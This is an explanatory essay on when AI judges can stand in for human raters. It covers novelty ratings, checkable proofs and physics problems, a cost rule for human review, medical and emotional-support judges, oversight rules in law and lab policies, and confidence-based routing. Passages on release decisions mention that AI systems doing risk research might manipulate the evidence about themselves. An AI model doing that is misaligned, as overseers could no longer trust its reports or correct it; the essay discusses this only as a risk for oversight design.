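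These judges date from 2025, so their low correlations are weak evidence about current models. The scientists' ratings are also an odd standard for novelty. Scientists gave lower novelty scores to hypotheses that resembled their own, so each rating partly depends on what the rater had already thought of. The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses.

### When a change of prompt reverses the verdict

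Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much a verdict on novelty depends on how the developer sets up the judge. They took 154 abstracts of highly rated papers accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of each paper's reviewers had praised its originality and none had disputed it. The researchers paired each abstract with an idea they expected to be less original. In one set of pairs, the idea came from a rejected paper whose reviewers had criticised its originality. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the idea in a single attempt. Six GPT and Claude models judged the pairs.

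One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another left out that sentence and only asked which idea was novel. On the 154 pairs with an AI-written idea, leaving out the sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed its verdict on 86 pairs. For each of those 86, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, whichever idea is more original.

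On pairs of human papers, the same edit changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points, compared with 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. On AI-written ideas, however, GPT-5.4 was the less steady of the two, so a developer who chose the steadier model on human papers would have chosen the less steady judge of AI-written ideas. This is good evidence that unfamiliar cases are a problem in their own right, since a judge's steadiness on one kind of idea did not predict its steadiness on the other.

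The same instability affects comparisons between idea-generating systems. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared a stronger model's ideas with a weaker one's, changing only the prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

The accuracy figures rest on the assumption that each AI-written idea was less original than the paper it was paired with. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong, without knowing who had written what, and chose the human idea every time. This supports the assumption, but it is only one person's opinion.

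Some judges also did well. When rating one idea at a time, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 score between 85 and 93 out of 100 in every setup that included AI-written ideas. A developer could not have known in advance which model and format would perform this consistently.

### What might cause the errors?

Wording may be one cause. Experts in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study said many AI questions imitated the way papers describe gaps in research without being original. The judges may reward such language, but the study didn't change the wording to test this. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in their study in the same format, with a purpose and a mechanism. The verdicts became even less stable, and some edits to the prompt changed more than two-thirds of them. So differences in style between people and AI don't explain the instability, although some stock phrases may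 have survived the rewriting.

AI judges also avoid low and high scores. Bao and colleagues told the judges to use the extremes when an idea was clearly poor or excellent, but this increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33. When the researchers used the scores to pick the more novel of two hypotheses, the judges agreed with the scientists on just 30% to 43% of 5,000 pairs, partly because they often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score. When the judges compared the hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientists on 53% to 61%.

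Direct comparison therefore helps, but it has its own problems. The judges' preferences changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question they asked the judges in a logically equivalent way. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' full dataset, both judges scored GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' question in 27% of cases when they saw the questions separately, and in 49% when they saw them side by side.

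A third possibility is that AI judges lack the knowledge of earlier work needed to tell whether an idea is original. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges the abstracts of five related papers, accuracy rose by up to 16 points for some judges but stayed the same or fell for others. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited literature searches, scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. More reasoning rarely helped much. Lail's experiment with dice showed that developers can't count on a judge to report low confidence when it lacks knowledge.

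Giving an AI judge related papers may not help it assess originality, as an example from Sternlicht and colleagues suggests. Without related papers, the judge agreed with the reviewers that an idea joining two concepts was original. After seeing papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The papers showed that the concepts already existed, but not whether combining them was original.

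AI judges can learn some of what experts value. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. On pairs of hypotheses it had not seen, the model agreed with the scientist about which was more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. This suggests that part of the problem is a lack of suitable training. But the training labels had to come from scientists, and Bao and colleagues expect such a model to need new labels as each field's standards change.

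### How well could any judge do?

Experts disagree so much about novelty that even an excellent judge could not match them closely. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three people rated the novelty of AI-written ideas. The average correlation between two raters was 0.42 when they judged novelty against a given set of papers, and 0.14 for "global novelty", which presumably means novelty against the literature as a whole.

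An AI judge's scores correlated with the average of the three people's ratings at 0.68 for the given papers and 0.50 for global novelty. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so these correlations don't show that the judge agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. The reliability formula used for SummEval's panels gives a fairer comparison. With raters this inconsistent, the highest correlation any judge could be expected to reach is about 0.83 for the given papers and 0.58 for global novelty. The AI judge came fairly close to both limits, which is a good result, but matching such an unreliable average doesn't establish much about originality.

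Another favourable result comes from *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026). GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two proposals was more original in about 72% of roughly 60 comparisons, excluding ties.

That sample is small, and none of the three studies with poor results tested a judge as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so their findings may already be partly out of date. The favourable results don't show whether the agreement would hold with a different prompt.

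### New work that can be checked

Someone can go through a new calculation again and find any mistake, but no procedure can show who is right when experts and an AI judge disagree about whether a question is obvious.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day. One required the solver to find a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically. The researchers made sure that almost every answer was a number or a sequence of numbers, so that checking it didn't require judging how well it was explained.

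GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. At first the researchers thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each time, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. As with Airbnb's annotators, if the researchers had treated the human answers as the reference, they would have counted some of the model's correct answers as errors. But if the model and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have checked them again.

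Faulty human solutions also distort older physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 questions from the HLE-Physics benchmark on which a model's answers had been marked wrong. It attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark and only eight to the model. It also found errors in 30 of 50 questions from a test on the physics of solids and liquids. After these were corrected, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87%.

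Chandra and colleagues' problems were new only in a limited way, since they were what the paper calls "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a slightly different case. The only one that GPT-6 Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution involved some play on the terms of the question. AI may be less reliable when a problem needs a new method, but checking the answer would catch its errors there too.

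Mathematics has the most thorough check. Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. This spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. Referees of ordinary papers have to decide subjectively whether a proof has enough detail to count, as Lance Fortnow noted on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), but they don't have to when the proof is written in Lean.

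Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The proof checker can also have bugs. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from Trail of Bits, described a bug that had let Lean accept a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

### Correct, original and important

A program that checks proofs can establish that a proof is correct, but not that it is original or important. A conjecture that an internal OpenAI model disproved in May 2026 shows the difference. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitable square grid, the number grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number would stay below n<sup>1+ε</sup>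 once n was large enough. The model found arrangements that reach n<sup>1+ε</sup> for some fixed ε and arbitrarily large n.

Mathematicians soon had no doubt that the result was correct. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the disproof that they had verified themselves. Their version works with ε of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, which is tiny but enough to disprove the conjecture. Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, a group at Logical Intelligence released a formalised version that computers can check (cited in *Automation Without Understanding*, 2026).

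The proof's originality is more a matter of judgment. The proof builds the points from number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. Alon and colleagues write that using number fields to look for counterexamples was "not altogether new". The infinite sequences of fields that the proof needs were already well known, and one of its central counting arguments resembles earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues say the new ingredient was using ever larger fields instead of the single field used in the grid construction.

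An AI judge given the earlier papers could call this disproof a direct combination of existing ingredients, as Sternlicht and colleagues' judge did with the idea that joined two concepts. That would be partly true, but perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture, and none of them had combined these ingredients to disprove it. Deciding how much credit the disproof deserves takes a sense of which steps mathematicians find hard or surprising, and mathematicians may reasonably disagree.

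Importance can be even harder to judge. In September, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow called it an incredible accomplishment, but one reader commented that OpenAI had solved the problem without advancing the science. Another asked whether the same was true of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in the early 2000s. A third replied that Perelman's techniques had since proved useful for other things. By that standard, a proof's importance depends partly on what other mathematicians later do with it, which neither a person nor an AI judge can check when the proof first appears.

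Chandra and colleagues see a similar gap in physics. In their experience, AI agents that propose new problems dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting, much like the narrow questions in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study. They stress that this is an impression they have not measured.

A journal could divide the review of a new proof accordingly. Software can check the steps, and AI can search for the closest earlier results and explain how the new one differs. Mathematicians would then confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and decide whether the difference from earlier results matters.

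## How should the cost of an error change the choice?

The last of the four criteria is stakes. A wrong diagnosis may kill a patient, whereas a wrong verdict on a research question may only waste a scientist's week. Higher stakes are a reason to want fewer errors, so giving a case to a person helps only if that person makes fewer errors than the AI labeler. Many people nonetheless conclude that judgments like the diagnosis should stay with people because the stakes are high.

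### When review pays for itself

Suppose an AI labeler has judged a case, and a developer is deciding whether to escalate it to a person, whose verdict will be final. The AI labeler is wrong with probability p<sub>A</sub> and the person with probability p<sub>H</sub>. An error costs C and a review costs R. Keeping the AI's verdict has an expected cost of p<sub>A</sub>C, while escalating costs p<sub>H</sub>C + R. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

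(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>H</sub>) × C > R

Human review is worthwhile when the reduction in the probability of an error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the review. If the AI labeler is wrong 8% of the time, a human reviewer is wrong 4% of the time and a review costs $2, then review is worthwhile when an error costs more than $2 ÷ 0.04, or $50. The table shows the expected cost per case for this reviewer and for one who is wrong 10% of the time.

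| Cost of an error | AI alone | Reviewer wrong 4% of the time | Reviewer wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.80 | $2.40 | $3 |
| $50 | $4 | $4 | $7 |
| $500 | $40 | $22 | $52 |
| $100,000 | $8,000 | $4,002 | $10,002 |

If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, accuracy gives no reason to escalate at any stake. Higher stakes only increase the loss.

The rule is simple enough that at least one content-moderation system applies a version of it, but its inputs are hard to get right. The error rates must fit the kind of case being judged, and an AI labeler that is wrong 8% of the time overall may be wrong far more often on some kinds. Someone also has to decide what an error costs, such as whether leaving a grieving user feeling dismissed is a $5 error or a $500 one. With the better reviewer, a person should look at the case if the error costs $500, but not if it costs $5.

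The developer could also add a second AI judge. If this costs two cents and lowers the error rate from 8% to 6%, it pays for itself when an error costs more than $1. With the second judge in place, a person is the better choice only when an error costs more than $99, about twice the original threshold.

This works only if the second judge catches the first one's errors. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five AI judges for a program that coaches dental hygiene students. They warn that judges can agree and still be wrong, for example because they share a bias, and that only experts who grade independently can show whether the scores are right.

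### What the rule leaves out

The rule calculates the cost of each case separately, but an AI labeler may make the same mistake in millions of conversations. Suppose it wrongly approves replies that tell bereaved users "everyone goes through this" in 50,000 of five million conversations, and each error costs $1. No single reply justifies a $2 review, but the total harm is $50,000, so a $10,000 investigation that found and fixed the fault would be well worth the money.

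The investigation would examine the labeler and a sample of its verdicts, not every case. People have some advantage here, because one reviewer's blind spot affects only the cases that reviewer sees. A different AI judge might also find the fault, but this is less likely because the leading models have similar values and reasons. People can share faults too, as the annotators who preferred assertive answers did.

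Review is worth more when errors can't be undone. Suppose that when a platform wrongly removes a comment, the harm is $5 if the author appeals and gets it back, and $100 if the comment is gone for good. If the platform restores 90% of the comments it wrongly removes, the average error costs $14.50, and the $2 review in the first example costs more than it saves. If it can't restore any, each error costs $100 and the review is worth paying for.

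The easiest response to high stakes is often to make the decision reversible, by hiding a comment before deleting it or releasing a model to a few users first. Where that isn't possible, it can be worth waiting for more evidence, since waiting keeps both options open. These are reasons for caution and better judgment, whether a person or an AI decides. Appeals protect only people who know what happened, so they don't help a user who never sees the better reply that a gate held back.

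The rule also gives every error the same cost. But approving a harmful reply (a miss) may do much more damage than blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). Suppose that in 100 cases the AI labeler makes seven misses and one false alarm, and the person makes two misses and eight false alarms. The person makes more errors, but if a miss costs $200 and a false alarm $10, the AI's errors cost $1,410, while the person's errors and fees cost $680. If a miss costs $10 and a false alarm $200, the AI's errors cost $270, while the person's errors and fees cost $1,820.

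A developer worried about missed errors therefore needs a stricter judge, which could be a person or an AI judge told to flag doubtful cases. AI judges may well be too lenient without such instructions. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and two independent clinicians assessed whether 50 responses handled uncertainty appropriately. One clinician approved 52% of the responses and the other 70%. All four AI judges approved more than the stricter clinician did, so a majority vote among them would not have corrected this leniency. The sample is small, and the clinicians differed enough that a developer who asks for "clinical standards" still has to choose how strict to be.

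Finally, somebody may have to answer for the decision, which means explaining it, hearing objections, having the power to change it, and facing consequences if it was negligent. Unlike the other considerations here, accountability favours people however accurate the AI becomes, because an AI labeler can produce an explanation but can't lose a licence or pay compensation.

People can answer for labels without doing the labelling themselves. The head of a radiology department can answer for software that sorts scans without reading every scan, provided she chose it, knows how often it fails and can switch it off. But when a verdict denies a particular person something, whoever answers for it also needs to have looked at the case.

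### How AI judges do where mistakes are serious

Bad judgments in emotional support can do real harm. Kumar and colleagues, who compared experts, crowdworkers and Gemini 2.5 Pro on empathic conversations, cite cases in which chatbots encouraged delusions or suicide. The median agreement between the experts and the AI model was 0.60, but agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the 21 questions. The table gives five of these questions.

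| Question | Two experts | Experts and AI | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the supporter encourage the other person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| How much practical advice did the supporter give? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Did the supporter validate the other person's emotions? | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Were the responses relevant? | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Did the supporter dismiss the other person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

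The AI model generally agreed with the experts more on questions where the experts agreed with each other. These tended to be about things one can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Dismissal was an exception. The experts agreed with each other moderately well, but the AI model hardly agreed with them. This is worrying because a developer who screens replies to bereaved users would probably care about dismissal more than anything else in the table.

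The exact figures deserve some caution. Kumar and colleagues compared the AI model with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, so scoring higher than the experts doesn't show that the model judged better. Each question covered only 50 conversations, and if few of those contained a dismissive reply, a handful of labels could have changed the 0.17 considerably. The model also dates from early 2025.

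In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) treats this range as a reason not to replace human ratings after a single check of overall agreement. Kim accepts that such a check may be enough to compare models when the stakes are low, but not to audit mental health chatbots or the quality of clinical care, where undetected errors have serious consequences.

The results in medicine are just as uneven. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,217 scores from seven earlier studies in which physicians had scored answers by doctors and AI models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then used the published rubrics to score answers to five kinds of task. The table shows how closely the physicians agreed with one another and how closely the best AI judge agreed with them.

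| Task | Physicians with one another | Best AI judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about managing a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

One can apply the cost rule to these figures by counting every disagreement with a physician as an error, although this is crude because the physician may be wrong. If a review costs $10, reviewing the management cases is worthwhile once an error costs more than about $91. Reviewing the emergency cases is never worthwhile by this count, though a mistake there could be just as serious.

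The last column also makes the AI judges look better than they would in practice, because it shows only the best judge for each task, and nobody could have picked those without the physicians' scores. Gemini did well on the landmark cases, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. A hospital also couldn't correct a judge with a single adjustment for strictness. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published cases, giving an average score of 71% against the physicians' 88%, but the most lenient on the emergency cases, giving 82% against their 78%.

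Adding more judges did not solve the problem. All three combined agreed with the physicians on 83% of the published cases and 44% of the landmark cases, and the best single judge did better on both.

Buckley and colleagues improved a judge by training it on physicians' scores for between two and 46 cases per task. The trained judge, PrecepTron, is a version of Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. Training raised its agreement with physicians on the published cases from 82% to 92%, as high as the physicians' agreement with each other. On the landmark cases, agreement rose from 46% to 61%, still below Gemini's 68%. PrecepTron matched or beat the physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. Showing the untrained model five scored examples in the prompt was less dependable, and it lowered agreement on the Healer cases from 76% to 67%. At least for tasks like these, physicians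 may achieve more by training and testing a judge than by reviewing its verdicts one at a time.

A judge trained this way also learns the physicians' leniency and the faults of their rubric. When GPT-5 read at most about the first 40 words of recent published cases, its ten guesses included the right diagnosis 42% of the time, but its first guess was right only 12% of the time. Buckley and colleagues suspect that some rubrics reward good guesses instead of clinical reasoning. If so, physicians who applied the same rubric would make the same mistake, and having them review the rubric would be more useful than having them review individual scores.

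AI judges can also be good enough for one decision and not for another. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with medical specialists about which AI tool was best, but not about how the others ranked. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, their average agreement with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. Such judges might help a hospital choose one tool to buy, but they would not help it decide which tools to ban.

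*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that LLM judges agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that agreement varied widely between tasks, rubrics and models. So a developer who knows only that a judgment is medical, or that lives depend on it, has little basis for predicting whether a person would make fewer errors than an AI labeler.

### Where institutions keep the last word for people

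Laws and company policies that reserve something for people usually reserve the decision. They seldom concern who produced the labels behind it.

Under the EU AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

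This requires that people be able to step in, but it doesn't oblige them to check each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This check isn't required in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under the law.

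The rule does not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the requirements for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 14 does not require that people label the data used to train or test a system.

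Leading AI developers have rules about who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's experts assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose.

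Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership makes the final decision to approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) adds that the verdict on whether a model has reached a risk threshold is informed by scalable tests but also reflects "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out, which makes sense if a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. The procedure may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

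These policies specify who signs off on a decision, but they don't require people to grade the test answers behind it, and AI judges could grade most of them. According to Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may also be able to manipulate the evidence. The policy therefore recommends very high standards of proof at that point. A chief executive's signature offers little protection if AI models produced every number in the report and nobody checked any independently.

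### Do high stakes always require a person?

Someone can accept the cost rule and still want a person to make every high-stakes judgment because they distrust the numbers used in it. Measured error rates come from past cases, so they may miss the worst error if nobody has seen it before. A person might notice something the rubric leaves out. When an error would cost $10 million, a $2 review pays for itself even if it prevents only one error in five million cases, so skipping it seems reckless.

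The reply is that a reviewer may not prevent any errors, or may add some. Reviewers who see an AI's verdict first tend to go along with it, and people who have learned to trust an accurate system are less likely to notice when it fails. The effect of a review depends on d, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches, and on f, the share of its correct verdicts that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate falls by

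p<sub>A</sub>d − (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)f

With an AI labeler that is wrong 8% of the time and a $2 review, four reviewers would have these effects:

| Reviewer | Errors caught (d) | Correct verdicts overturned (f) | Error rate after review | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 8.0% | Never pays |
| Skims | 10% | 0% | 7.2% | $250 |
| Reads carefully | 50% | 0% | 4.0% | $50 |
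| Reads carefully but overrules too readily | 50% | 5% | 8.6% | Never pays |

The reviewer who overrules too readily catches half of the AI's errors but still makes the results slightly worse, because the AI has many more correct verdicts to overturn than wrong ones. This problem gets worse as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer would raise the error rate to 5.9%.

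A reviewer who approves everything can do more harm than the table shows. Managers may drop other safeguards because somebody has signed off on each case. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on a reviewer who had two minutes and only the AI's summary, and who could not realistically have decided otherwise.

This reply refutes the idea that any reviewer will do, but one with enough time, relevant information the AI lacks and the authority to overrule it may still be well worth the money. An organisation can find out by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue, including some the AI got wrong, and measuring d and f. If the reviewer catches almost none of the errors, the organisation would gain more by spending the money on a better judge or on making decisions easier to reverse. A named person can still answer for the system as a whole.

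The test is hardest to apply to the highest-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model. There is no long record of such decisions with known outcomes, so nobody can calculate how often people or AI judges get them wrong, and the cost rule can't settle them. The case for leaving these decisions to people rests on accountability and on the risk that AI models would distort the evidence about themselves. It also depends on those people having access to evidence that the models did not produce.

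## Can a system choose which cases a person should see?

To apply the cost rule to a single case, a developer needs to know how likely the AI labeler is to be wrong about that case, which may be far from its overall error rate. Routing systems try to estimate this, usually in four steps:

1. The AI labeler judges the case, for example by marking a reply to the grieving woman as dismissive or not.
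2. A signal estimates how likely that label is to match the panel's.
3. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system accepts the AI's label.
4. If it doesn't, the system escalates the case to a person, whose label replaces the AI's.

The threshold determines how many cases people see, but those cases are more likely than others to contain errors only if the signal predicts errors. Otherwise, the system does no better than choosing cases at random.

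### Signals that a label may be wrong

When a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If it gives the label "dismissive" a probability of 0.97, the system can treat that number as the labeler's confidence. The system can also ask the model how confident it is.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared both signals against a method called simulated annotators. The judge sees five examples of one person's preferences, then compares two replies. It repeats this with examples from four other people, and the system averages the five sets of probabilities. If the simulated people disagree, the average confidence is low.

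The table shows how well each signal separated right verdicts from wrong ones on pairs of chatbot answers. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
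| Simulated annotators | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Much of GPT-4 Turbo's gain seems to have come from varying the examples rather than from imitating real people. When Jung and colleagues assigned the preferences in the examples at random, the figure was still 0.71.

These models are long out of date, and stated confidence has become much more informative, at least where there is a right answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra state a probability for every permitted label. On the table's scale, its confidence scored 0.89 on ordinary comparisons of replies and 0.91 on hard questions about knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. Lail found stated confidence almost useless, but the model in that study was predicting how a group would divide.

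A judge's stated confidence can still be much higher than its accuracy. Li and colleagues also had three judges look for false claims in 200 general chatbot answers without any reference text. The judges matched the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, while their average confidence was between 91% and 96%.

Repeated runs are another possible signal, but they cost more and often add little. Jung and colleagues had Mistral 7B reason through each comparison 20 times and measured how much its reasoning varied. The best measure scored 0.57, below the simulated annotators' 0.63. A model can also make the same mistake every time, as Tiwari's very consistent judges did.

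Changing something that shouldn't matter, such as which reply comes first, can help more. When Li and colleagues swapped the order, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed some of its verdicts, and it had been at least 90% confident in about half of those. Averaging its probabilities over both orders improved its score from 0.82 to 0.91.

A developer can also compare the labels of several models. People tend to disagree about the texts that models label differently, but this signal misses any mistake that the models share. Finally, a developer can train a second model to predict the labeler's errors from several signals, but this requires cases that people have already labelled.

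### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A labeler that reports 90% confidence may be right only 75% of the time, so the developer can't choose a threshold just by reading the number. Jung and colleagues set it with a calibration set, a random sample of cases that people have labelled. The developer picks the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable risk of choosing a bad threshold, δ. Starting with the strictest threshold, the developer then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement among the accepted cases:

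R<sup>+</sup> = max{R : P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ}

Here n is the number of accepted cases in the calibration set, and k is the number on which the AI disagreed with people. Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n cases if the AI disagrees on each with probability R. The limit is the highest true disagreement rate that would still produce k or fewer disagreements with probability at least δ. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last threshold before the limit exceeds α.

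Suppose people have labelled 200 replies, and the developer sets both α and δ at 10%.

| Threshold | Replies accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.80 | 130 | 8 | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.70 | 160 | 13 | 8.1% | 11.6% |

The developer should choose 0.80, which accepts 65% of the replies and sends the rest to people. The observed rate at 0.70 is also below 10%, but the true rate could easily be higher. A group with fewer than 22 accepted replies can't pass even with a perfect record, because its limit would not fall below 10%.

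The precaution makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people on pairs of summaries and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. When they chose GPT-4 Turbo's threshold by the observed rate, they reached the target in 48% of the splits. Their full method, which tried two cheaper models before GPT-4 Turbo, reached it in 91%, close to the 90% expected with δ = 10%. It accepted a model's judgment on 56% of the pairs.

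No people took part in their system, so the remaining pairs got no verdict. In a separate check on chatbot answers, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system declined, compared with 90% on pairs it accepted. Annotators disagreed somewhat more about the declined pairs, but most still agreed about most of them.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers agreement with a particular panel, so if that panel prefers assertive answers, the threshold will accept them. It also applies only to the average over all accepted cases. Suppose 5% of the accepted replies are to people who want the chatbot to speak as a dead relative. If the AI labeler is wrong on all of these and on 5% of the others, its overall error rate is 9.75%, which still meets the system's 10% target.

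New cases must also come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this rule by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. They still reached their targets more than 90% of the time. But the questions in both sets came from the same website, so the test doesn't show what would happen if users began asking for something new.

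The method also works best if agreement with people consistently rises with confidence. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that it doesn't always do so, even with simulated annotators. Stopping at the first threshold that fails should protect the guarantee in principle, but the system may stop too early and leave people with far more cases than necessary.

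Jin and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its input is the probabilities the judge gives when shown different examples of people's preferences. Training penalises the network unless it scores cases where the judge agreed with people higher than cases where it didn't, by at least a minimum margin. A larger margin makes the ranking more likely to hold for new cases but harder to learn, so training adjusts the margin too. They report that systems using this score reach their agreement targets more often.

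Choosing among many replies causes a further problem, because the judge has to spread its probability over all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter threshold led to less agreement with people. A score of 0 means never, and random order would give about 0.5. For one judge, the score rose from 0.14 with five candidate summaries to 0.34 with 20.

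Their method makes a shortlist that probably contains the reply people prefer, then either picks one reply from it or declines to choose. If each stage is right at least 95% of the time, the picks should match people's choices at least 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). This assumes that when the judge is more confident in its pick, the shortlist is no less likely to contain the preferred reply. Their data support this assumption, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

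### Predicting errors in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a router for content moderation. For each item and category, such as violence, the AI labeler states its confidence and answers with one of four codes: no, yes, not enough evidence, or policy unclear. A simple statistical model then predicts whether the answer is correct, using the stated confidence, the two inconclusive codes, and measures of how the labeler spread its probability over the possible answers.

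The tests used 1,680 English texts, which people had labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, for all seven labelers, the combined predictor separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single token-probability measure. For GPT-4o mini, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.93. On the videos, the predictor improved on the best single measure for only three of nine labelers. The video results may be weaker partly because the predictor had about 800 training examples for the videos, compared with about 3,500 for the texts.

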